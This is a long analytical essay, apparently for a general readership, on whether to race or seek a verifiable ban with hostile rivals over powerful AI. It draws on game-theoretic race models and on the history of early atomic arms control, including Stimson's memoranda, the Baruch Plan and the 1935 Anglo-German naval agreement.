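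So bad governments would have to cheat *successfully* often enough to raise *q* above their chance of winning an open race, not just cheat more often than good ones. If a rival is certain to try cheating but inspectors would catch it in time in four cases out of five, *q* is 0.2. Estimating *q* requires evidence from the history of arms control on how often brutal governments cheat, and a technical assessment of how well inspectors could catch them.

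### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

The comparison so far assumes that a race carries a 10% risk of disaster however much the two sides fear each other. This probably understates the risk of racing. The best-known model of why is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which studies teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the table, a team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster.

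Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that's the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore overtake if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

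which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It can expect the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5) from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and will take almost any risk to prevent it. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% even though its lead hasn't changed.

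Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team the same enmity, but in their derivation the *e* in Δ/*e* is the follower's. The leader cuts corners because the follower is desperate to stop it from winning, and the result would be the same even if the leader didn't much mind losing. If the United States is ahead in AI, the danger in this model depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on America's opinion of the Chinese government.

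The model doesn't include a ban, so it can't be used to compare a ban with a race. But it does suggest that *d*, the risk of disaster in a race, should rise with enmity. Suppose that risk is 10% between friends and 40% between bitter enemies. At full enmity, racing is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 instead of 0.63. A ban with an even chance of successful cheating is still worth 0.45, so it's now the better choice. In fact, the ban is now better whenever *q*, the chance of successful cheating, is below about 0.53, where before it had to be below 0.3. Someone who wants to race because the rival is so hostile should therefore check whether the hostility has also made the race more dangerous.

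### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability.

If two teams have full enmity and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give a disaster risk of zero when the teams know neither capability, 33% when each knows only its own and about 42% when each knows both. A team that knows neither has little reason to cut corners, because it can't tell whether a small gain in speed would change the result. It has more reason to do so when it can see a rival just behind it, because a small gain could then decide the race.

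The exception is when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. The race can then be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. But it is always safest when no team knows any capability, even its own. In 2013 the three authors thought that AI research was close to this last case, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That's less true now that companies publish test scores and can see roughly who is ahead.

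More teams usually mean more danger. In the example with no information, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk from zero to 60%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The paper recommends merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust between countries, each of which would lower enmity or the number of competitors. It also suggests agreements to escape the race when it is particularly dangerous.

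### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and about 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the safety level is again Δ/*e*.

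More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to win the race. Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In one of the paper's simulations, with enmity at 0.9, this knowledge is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it's above. So openness between rivals may help early on, when nobody knows what will work, but do harm near the finish.

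They look for these patterns in history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officers already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles of its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. This shows that secrecy can make a country race against a lead that doesn't exist, but it supports the model only loosely, because the Americans built more missiles, whereas the model is about how many precautions a state skips.

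In this model, enmity (*e*) depends on the relationship between the rivals and on how much power the technology gives the winner. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. But even bitter enemies have little reason to skip tests on a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race wouldn't hurt much. A government can therefore overestimate *e* by misjudging either the rival or the technology.

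Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider each side's type of government, assuming that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. They base this on an analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. On that assumption, races between autocracies are the riskiest. But a democracy also takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful rival. This weakens the case for trusting a democracy to build safely when its rival is an autocracy.

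### The frustrated laggard

Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, follows a race over time as two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* always below 1, so both sides would rather lose than cause a disaster.

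Most of the results depend on several factors at once, but Stafford and colleagues found that more enmity always either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

They also found that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to wait, and two states that are level can both be fairly cautious, because each has a fair chance of winning safely. The danger comes from a state that is behind, hates the idea of losing and has technology just good enough to win with if it gambles. The leader may then take more risks itself, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Against such a bitter enemy, a bigger lead is safer only if it's big enough to make the enemy give up.

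A comfortable American lead would give American companies more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope, but it might also push a capable and frightened China into deploying AI it doesn't understand.

Safety research can backfire in this model as well. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if each use carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Researchers who cut the risk from 21% to 16% might therefore increase the overall danger, because both states would start using a version they had been afraid to use. This matters less when enmity is high, since the states are probably using the dangerous version already.

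These are best-case results. They describe the safest outcome that neither side would have a reason to abandon, and real states might settle on a worse one. A related model by Stafford and Trager, *The IAEA Solution*, includes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances both sides do better by keeping this pact than by breaking it, so it can hold without anyone to enforce it.

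### Can a pause be the selfish choice?

Models from 2025 and 2026 deal more directly with whether rivals would stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the usual case for racing, which is based on a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that the size of the disaster makes no difference to the choice. Suppose a state expects that if it waits, its rival will deploy a dangerous AI. If the state deploys first, it faces some chance *p* of a disaster that does damage *D*. If it waits, the rival deploys and the state faces the same expected damage, *pD*. The two *pD* terms cancel out, whether *D* is a recession or the end of the world, so the choice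 depends only on what the state loses by coming second.

The algebra is correct, but it shares a weakness with the Lowy Institute's "suicide region" argument. Both assume that the rival will deploy the technology whatever this state does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the size of the catastrophe does matter. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and depends partly on how hostile the two sides are. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

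The states' incentives change at two values of *C*. Below the lower value, a state will race even if its rival pauses, so a mutual pause can't last. Above the higher value, a state will pause even if its rival races. Between them, the game is a stag hunt, in which both pausing and both racing are stable. The table gives the two values, calculated from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

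| | Mutual pause becomes stable | Each side pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), little uncertainty | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), little uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

If the winner takes all, a *C* of 1.6 means that catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat. Many people would say that extinction is easily that much worse. Far fewer would be sure that it is worse by 8.9 times the difference, and a government needs to be sure of that before it will pause alone.

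In this model a more hostile rival raises *W*, which raises both thresholds, so a worse rival favours racing. That fits the simple comparison. No state checks on another here, and a state that pauses while an equal rival races raises the rival's chance of winning to about 82%, from 50% if both race. The rival's hostility should count against a pause that helps it this much.

Roussel and colleagues also use "moratorium" in an unusual way. In their formulas, one state still wins safely in the end even when both pause. Their mutual pause is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban under which nobody builds the technology, which is another reason the fear of a rival's victory never goes away.

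### Danger, secrecy and time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the risk is low, the only stable pattern is for both to race. If it's high, endless racing no longer makes sense and the companies hold back. If it's in between, either pattern can last. A company holds back today partly because its rival will race tomorrow if it doesn't.

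The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are ordinary firms that care about profit. They hold back because a disaster would end both firms' profits, and neither needs to be good or to think well of the other. Hidden progress makes holding back harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

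Companies can race without much hostility between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If they race, they get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that suited them all, that stage would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but the laboratories hurry for an ordinary reason. Each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and counts only its own share of the danger, and replacing a wicked competitor with a decent one wouldn't change that.

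Of these models, the one in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the same economist (Gan, 2026), is the closest to the choice between racing and a checked ban. In it, two countries can agree to pause, pay for monitoring and respond if they catch each other cheating. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

The countries need more monitoring the longer the pause lasts. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program would advance faster in its second year than in its first. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. The agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months,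 and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't sign.

In the simple comparison, this would mean that *q* rises gradually the longer a ban lasts, even if the rival's government does not change. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in about four months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On this model, a friendly country with very large data centres could be harder to hold to a pause than a hostile one with few chips.

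### What the models leave out

These models are useful for seeing how the parts of a race fit together, but they are not forecasts. Most of their numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured enmity or the safety level of a national AI program. Results that hold in several models, such as enmity making races more dangerous, deserve more weight than any particular percentage.

Most of these models treat a country as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues admit that a party facing an election may prefer a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. The head of an AI company or a general may also gain from a race that his country would do better to avoid. Other countries would share in any disaster, but they usually make no decisions in the model.

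Enmity is also fixed from the start in these models. In reality, a race can create enmity, because each side's secrecy and threats confirm the other's fears. Years of inspections under a ban might reduce it, and if so, the models leave out one of the ban's benefits. They could also leave out a drawback, since catching one side cheating would probably make relations worse than if nobody had signed anything.

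Sabotage and war are also missing from the models, although a state that expects to lose might attack its rival's laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this danger but set it aside to concentrate on accidents. Several of the models also end when one side wins, which assumes that the loser would then stop trying to develop the technology.

For the question of the dictator, the most important omission is honesty. In the models by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues, every player keeps its word only when doing so serves its interests, so a democracy would cheat under the same conditions as a dictatorship. That will seem reasonable to people who think all governments follow their interests. But the models don't test the belief that dictators cheat even when they don't benefit, or that democracies keep promises even when it hurts them.

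## Should a pact wait until the rival changes its politics?

Some people would accept a ban with a hostile rival only after the rival had become a different kind of state. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, took both sides of this question in less than two months. In a memorandum he gave President Truman on 21 July 1945, he doubted that anyone could control atomic energy effectively while the Soviet Union was a police state. On 11 September he urged Truman to offer the Soviets a deal at once, without waiting for them to reform.

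### Freedom first

Stimson wrote the July memorandum a few days after the first atomic test, at Potsdam, where the Allies were settling the future of defeated Germany. He had seen how Soviet officials governed their part of Germany, and noted in his diary an atmosphere of repression everywhere.

In *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, Stimson argued that a free nation and a police state could not have permanently safe relations. Secret police make everyone suspicious, and suspicion weakens attempts to cooperate. An autocracy's policy also depends on "the life of one man", so his successor may drop whatever he agreed to. Stimson concluded that no world organisation could control atomic energy if one of its dominant members had a secret political police and no free speech.

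Stimson saw an opening in Stalin's constitution of 1936, which promised free speech, and he hoped to get the Soviets to put it into effect. He thought America could attach conditions to loans, bases and territory, and use its lead in atomic energy in the same way. Until the Soviets did so, America should tell them very little. Stimson was optimistic, since the worst of Stalin's purges came after the constitution was adopted. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, read the memorandum and agreed with the diagnosis, but he doubted that anyone could get the Soviet Union to change its system.

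Truman said he agreed with the memorandum too. But Stimson had told him that it was unofficial and didn't contain his matured opinions.

### What changed Stimson's mind

By September Stimson had decided that the United States couldn't use the bomb to bargain for political reform in the Soviet Union. In the letter that opens *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that he still wanted the Soviet Union to respect individual liberty, but that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change and become less likely to change. He expected change to come slowly and thought that working together on atomic energy might speed it up. This reversed his position in July, when he had wanted freedom to come before cooperation.

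His main reason was time. He expected the Soviets to need between four and 20 years to make a bomb. If America and Britain kept theirs to themselves, he thought the Soviets would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", and might already have done so. He cared less about exactly when the Soviets got the bomb than about whether they would be willing partners by then. He thought that if America negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would trust America less and work harder on their own bomb.

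Stimson had also changed his mind about using the bomb to bargain. In June he and Truman had discussed letting the Soviets into an atomic partnership in return for settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Krepon, in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, says Stimson turned against such bargaining as he thought about how to control the bomb. Krepon also suspects photographs of Hiroshima shocked Truman and his advisers into considering a partnership with Stalin. That's plausible, but Stimson didn't mention the photographs in his letter or memorandum.

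He proposed that, after talking to the British, America should offer to stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. America would lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one unless they all agreed. The three countries might also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. He wanted America to make the offer directly to Moscow because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a large international conference seriously.

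The proposal contained no inspections. Stimson wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", which was a risky rule for dealing with Stalin. He admitted that America might be gambling on Soviet good faith, but he thought the gamble was small because the Soviets would get the bomb anyway and a failed deal might only bring the date forward a little. America would also keep its existing bombs in storage at home, so if the Soviets broke the agreement, it could take them out long before the Soviets had many of their own.

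### The case against Stimson in Washington

Truman's cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson feared that America would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that it had scrapped warships after the previous war and ignored the danger until Pearl Harbor. The attorney general wanted America to stay militarily strong. But six people agreed with Stimson, and three more wanted to study the question further or wait six months.

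A history published by the US Energy Department's scientific information office, OSTI, nevertheless describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic. It adds that cabinet members mostly discussed sharing information about the bomb, although the core of Stimson's plan was a direct approach to Moscow. Nobody in the notes mentions the Soviet police state. Vinson's objection would have applied to a gift to any country.

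Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson, then backed him in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He reasoned that the American monopoly would last 20 years at most, and that scientists thought a war fought with the bombs built in a long arms race might end civilisation. He concluded that America should try to prevent the race even though it would start ahead.

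James Forrestal, the navy secretary, strongly opposed Stimson's offer to the Soviets. Pocketmags' *banking on the cold war* quotes his argument that the Russians were "essentially Oriental in their thinking", and that America shouldn't try to buy their understanding because "We tried that once with Hitler." The first claim is prejudice and supports nothing. The second treats the offer as if it asked for nothing in return. Britain and France got little more than a promise when they let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, whereas Stimson was asking the Soviets to stop work too. But Forrestal was partly right, because without inspectors America would also have had little more than a promise. In October he asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945).

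James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks. Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with, and in September he went to a conference of foreign ministers in London. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The ministers achieved very little, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. Stimson had been right about the bomb's diplomatic value, but Byrnes still opposed international talks and said that America must first see whether it could work out a decent peace.

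On 23 October he gave a much better reason, telling Forrestal and Patterson that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times, according to the State Department's minutes. American officials could hardly travel or get information in Romania and Bulgaria, and he thought the Soviet Union was considerably worse. When he asked Robert Oppenheimer whether full inspection was possible there, Oppenheimer "finally admitted that this situation was pretty bad".

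Byrnes asked for less than Stimson had wanted at Potsdam. A government can imprison poets and still let inspectors into its uranium plants. Stalin might well have refused inspections, but America could have asked for them without first asking him to give up his dictatorship.

Truman wavered. He told Stimson that America had to take the Soviets into its confidence, but in October he announced that he would talk to Britain and Canada first. In polls that September, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

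### Openness as part of the deal

In 1944, before anyone had a bomb, Niels Bohr had suggested that America and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin discussing how to control it. He thought countries could avoid an arms race only if each could see what the others were doing. He would therefore have made openness part of the agreement, whereas Stimson at Potsdam made it a condition for reaching one.

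Roosevelt met Bohr that summer and promised to raise the idea with Winston Churchill, as johnw recounts in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*. In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it in writing and said they wanted someone to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so Bohr's approach would have told Stalin less than the two leaders feared. But Bohr may have underestimated how much he was asking, because Stalin's government relied on secrecy and Stalin might have found open laboratories nearly as threatening as free newspapers.

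In November 1945 the wartime science chief, Vannevar Bush, proposed opening up in stages. Every country would first let foreign scientists into its research laboratories. If that went well, the countries would exchange practical information and set up inspections, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. If the Soviets kept their laboratories shut, America would find out before it had given up anything important.

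Staged deals let each side test whether the other keeps its promises while the stakes are low, though a patient cheat could keep the easy promises and break the hard one. America also had to decide what to do with its own bombs during the talks. Groves and Bush suggested that once the talks had gone far enough, America could stop making bombs and store its uranium and plutonium in bars. Turning the bars into bombs would take time, so other countries would be safer from a sudden attack.

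### A plan that didn't rely on good faith

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy. Its expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They tried to design a system that would be safe even if some governments wanted to cheat.

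*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, began as a search for a good system of inspection, but it rejected relying mainly on inspectors while each country ran its own atomic industry. The difficulty is that atomic energy has both peaceful and military uses, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) identify in *International Control of Powerful Technology* as the starting point of many such plans. A plant that separates uranium for power stations can also separate it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended.

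Barnard and colleagues wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to individual countries. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, because any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A country that seized the plants on its own soil would alarm the others, which would have plants too.

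This made it much less important whether a country could be trusted to keep an agreement, but it didn't solve Byrnes's problem, because somebody still had to search the Soviet Union for secret mines. The authority's geologists and engineers would have needed to travel freely in a country where American diplomats could barely leave the capital. The plan would also have ended the American monopoly sooner, though Barnard and colleagues thought it would end anyway.

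### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of steps

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. On 14 June 1946 he proposed that violators be punished and that no country be able to veto the punishment. Each permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could block the council's decisions. Baruch thought a ban would mean little if a country that broke it could veto its own punishment.

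The Soviets pointed out that America could usually count on a majority, so without the veto they could be outvoted and punished. They had reason to worry, but Baruch's clause removing the veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. Punishing a great power over atomic weapons would probably mean war, and a council vote wouldn't make that much easier. If the Soviets broke the agreement, America could respond without the council's permission. The clause was a serious obstacle to an agreement and added very little protection.

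Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. He wanted a convention that banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy all of them, finished or unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which takes the Soviet side. Only America had any to destroy, and under Baruch's plan it would give them up in stages, taking each step only after the matching controls were working.

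| Proposal | What comes first | Who takes the bigger risk meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson, July 1945 | The Soviet Union grants basic freedoms | The Soviet Union, facing an American monopoly |
| Stimson, September 1945 | All three powers stop making bombs | Whoever keeps the promise while another cheats |
| Bush, November 1945 | Countries open their research laboratories | The Soviet Union, but the first step is small |
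| Baruch, June 1946 | International controls begin | The Soviet Union, which reveals its plants while America has bombs |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | America destroys its bombs | The United States, which can't yet check for secret Soviet work |

Neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the beginning of July, America tested another atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific, which surely didn't reassure the Soviets. On 31 December, ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't work without the Soviets, and by early 1947 it had failed.

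### Why did the talks fail?

One explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and wouldn't have given it up on any terms. He ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima, before Stimson wrote his second memorandum. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many of these documents come from Stalin's own files, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

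This is good evidence that the talks had little chance, but weaker evidence that Soviet politics caused the failure. A democratic Russia might also have wanted a bomb after seeing its strongest rival destroy two cities. Britain and France were democracies and America's allies, and both later built their own bombs.

Another explanation is that America's terms were to blame. According to OSTI, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered changing the basic plan. They were bringing their soldiers home from Europe while large Soviet armies remained there, and they saw the bomb as the counterweight. Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) claims that Washington was counting on a long monopoly. Some officials were, but Baruch's plan would have ended the monopoly if it had worked.

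Even without Stalin's ambitions or Baruch's veto clause, one side would have had to go first. If the Soviets had let inspectors in first, America would have learned where their factories were while it could still bomb them. If America had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had to hope that the Soviets weren't secretly making some. Two well-governed rivals would have had the same problem, though they might have been less afraid of what the other would do in the meantime. Smaller steps can help, but a country that has handed over secrets or a map of its factories can't take them back if the next step fails.

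Stalin's determination is probably enough to explain why the full plan failed. It's harder to say what would have happened if Truman had made Stimson's direct offer in September 1945. The historian William Appleman Williams considered the failure to respond to Stimson one of the great tragedies of American diplomacy, according to History News Network. Making the offer itself would have had little downside, and Stalin's answer would have been informative. But if he had accepted, America would have stopped making bombs without any way to know whether the Soviet program had stopped too.

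### Should reform be a condition?

The most practical argument for waiting is that closed societies can hide cheating. A worker at a secret plant in a free country can talk to a journalist or an opposition politician, but in Stalin's Soviet Union he could expect a labour camp or worse for doing so. A ban that covers a closed society therefore has to depend more on what inspectors can see for themselves.

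Free countries can keep big secrets too, at least for a while. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, yet Truman learned little about it until he became president. The Franck Report warned that if America secretly prepared such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it, the world would hardly believe that America wanted to abolish such weapons by agreement. The Soviets therefore had reason to ask for inspections in America as well.

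Another argument for waiting is that deals can strengthen tyrants. If a democracy signs a treaty with a dictator, he may gain prestige, trade and useful technology, and his prisoners may feel abandoned. Whether this justifies refusing depends on the terms. A large loan might help him pay his secret police, but a ban on atomic bombs takes a weapon away from him, and a negotiator can agree to the ban without the loan. Refusing the ban wouldn't remove him from power, and he could go on building the bomb.

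People also hope to use a pact as leverage, as Stimson did in July. That can work if the dictator wants the pact more than he fears the reform. But a dictator who allows free speech could lose his power, and perhaps his life, so he is unlikely to grant it in exchange for a treaty. He might accept a narrower demand, such as letting inspectors visit certain plants at short notice, which would threaten him less and do more to stop him cheating.

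The main argument against waiting is that reform may come too late. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming free each year, a number invented for illustration. If the dictator needs four years to make a bomb, the chance that reform comes in time is only about 8%. If he needs 20 years, it is about 33%. Even if the yearly chance were 5%, the chance of reform within four years would be only about 19%. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, at the very start of Stimson's range of four to 20 years, and their citizens had nothing like free speech until the late 1980s.

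The leading country also loses bargaining power while it waits. An official paper in the State Department's files argued that America should do everything possible to establish controls before other countries had atomic weapons, because its lead would shrink with time. After 1949 America could no longer offer to give up a monopoly, and inspectors would have had to find hidden bombs as well as factories.

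Stimson's remark in July about one-man rule is also weaker than it looks. A newly elected president might abandon a treaty, just as a dictator's successor might. Reforms can also be reversed. Russia became much freer around 1990 but has since become far more repressive, so a pact that depended on Russian freedom would have lost its basis. Inspections can continue through changes like these if the government still lets the inspectors in.

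Waiting can still be reasonable. If the technology is decades away, or reform has already begun, a democracy may lose little by waiting. If nobody can check whether a pact is being kept, a bad government's promise may be too unreliable to justify signing. But in these cases the argument for waiting depends on the timetable and on what inspectors can see, and both can be investigated without deciding how wicked the government is.

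### Robert Wright's test

People who want America to win the AI race usually judge China by how it treats its own citizens. In February 2026 the writer Robert Wright argued in his newsletter, Nonzero, that they should look at how countries treat each other. He granted, for the sake of argument, that China's authoritarian system makes a Chinese victory especially worrying, but asked why an American victory wouldn't be worrying in a different way.

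Wright's test is whether a country obeys the UN Charter's ban on attacking other states without provocation. He wrote that America had attacked Iran in June 2025, had invaded Venezuela in January 2026 and was gathering forces for another attack on Iran. He also listed American attacks on Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989, Serbia in 1999, and Iraq in 2003 and 2020, and he didn't blame President Trump alone. He wrote that China had not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He imagined a neutral visitor from space deciding which country would do more damage with a technology that let it dominate the planet, and he doubted that the visitor would obviously pick China.

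He said that the thought of a Chinese victory gave him no comfort and that he couldn't wholly dismiss the concerns about either country. He wants America to talk to China, with some international governance of AI as the long-term goal.

Wright is correct that how a government treats its own people is an imperfect guide to its foreign policy. Americans have had free speech and elections through all the wars on his list. His method also makes it harder for a country to excuse its behaviour abroad by citing its good intentions.

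The count is disputable. It starts in 1979, which leaves out China's earlier wars, and it includes only assaults on sovereign states, which gives little weight to armed clashes over disputed territory. In 1988, for example, Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese servicemen in a fight over a reef. China's restraint may also be partly due to weakness. For most of this period it couldn't have fought a war on the other side of the world, whereas America could and often did. China might therefore behave differently if nobody could stop it.

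The best reply, though, is that a country that dominated the planet would rule foreigners, or at least decide what their governments could do, rather than deal with them only as neighbours. Its treatment of the people it already rules would then be important evidence, and China's record on that is much worse. Stimson had a similar fear at Potsdam, after he had seen Soviet officials governing Germans.

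The reply isn't conclusive either. Democracies have often denied people abroad the rights that their own citizens enjoy. Stimson himself had governed the Philippines for the United States, and Filipinos had not elected him. So a fair judge would have to look at how each country has treated its citizens, other countries and foreigners under its control. These records could reasonably lead someone to prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one, but a ban that inspectors could check would prevent both.

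## Have untrusted governments kept arms control agreements?

In June 1935 Britain reached an arms agreement with Adolf Hitler. This is the closest real case to the thought experiment, because it involves the same dictator and both countries could have built the weapons they agreed to limit. Governments have made many other agreements with rivals they distrusted, with mixed results. The Soviet Union, for example, broke one treaty on a huge scale and destroyed 1,846 missiles under another.

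### Hitler's naval agreement

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines or any ship larger than a 10,000-ton cruiser, according to RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015). By 1935 Hitler was openly ignoring the treaty's military terms. Germany launched its first new submarine three days before it signed the agreement with Britain, so it must have started building while the ban still applied.

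Britain settled for higher limits rather than risk a war it didn't want by trying to enforce the old ones. The UK Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) accepted a German offer to limit its fleet's total tonnage to 35% of the British Commonwealth's, permanently and "in all circumstances". Germany could have up to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or match it if Germany gave notice and discussed the matter first. There were no inspections. The British government called the deal highly satisfactory, according to a news report of the time in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

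Hitler didn't mean to keep the agreement for long. Before the end of that month he told the head of his navy that Germany would eventually bring its fleet to full strength and use it against Britain, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*. But the German fleet stayed below 35% until the war, because the shipyards couldn't build faster. When Germany claimed equality in submarines in December 1938, it was using a right Britain had granted.

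Germany's clearest breach was in the size of individual ships. A second agreement, in 1937, limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but Germany built the *Bismarck* at nearly 42,000 while telling Britain that it met the limit. British naval intelligence largely believed the German figure. In early 1939 Hitler ordered a fleet with ten battleships, which could hardly have fitted within the 35% limit.

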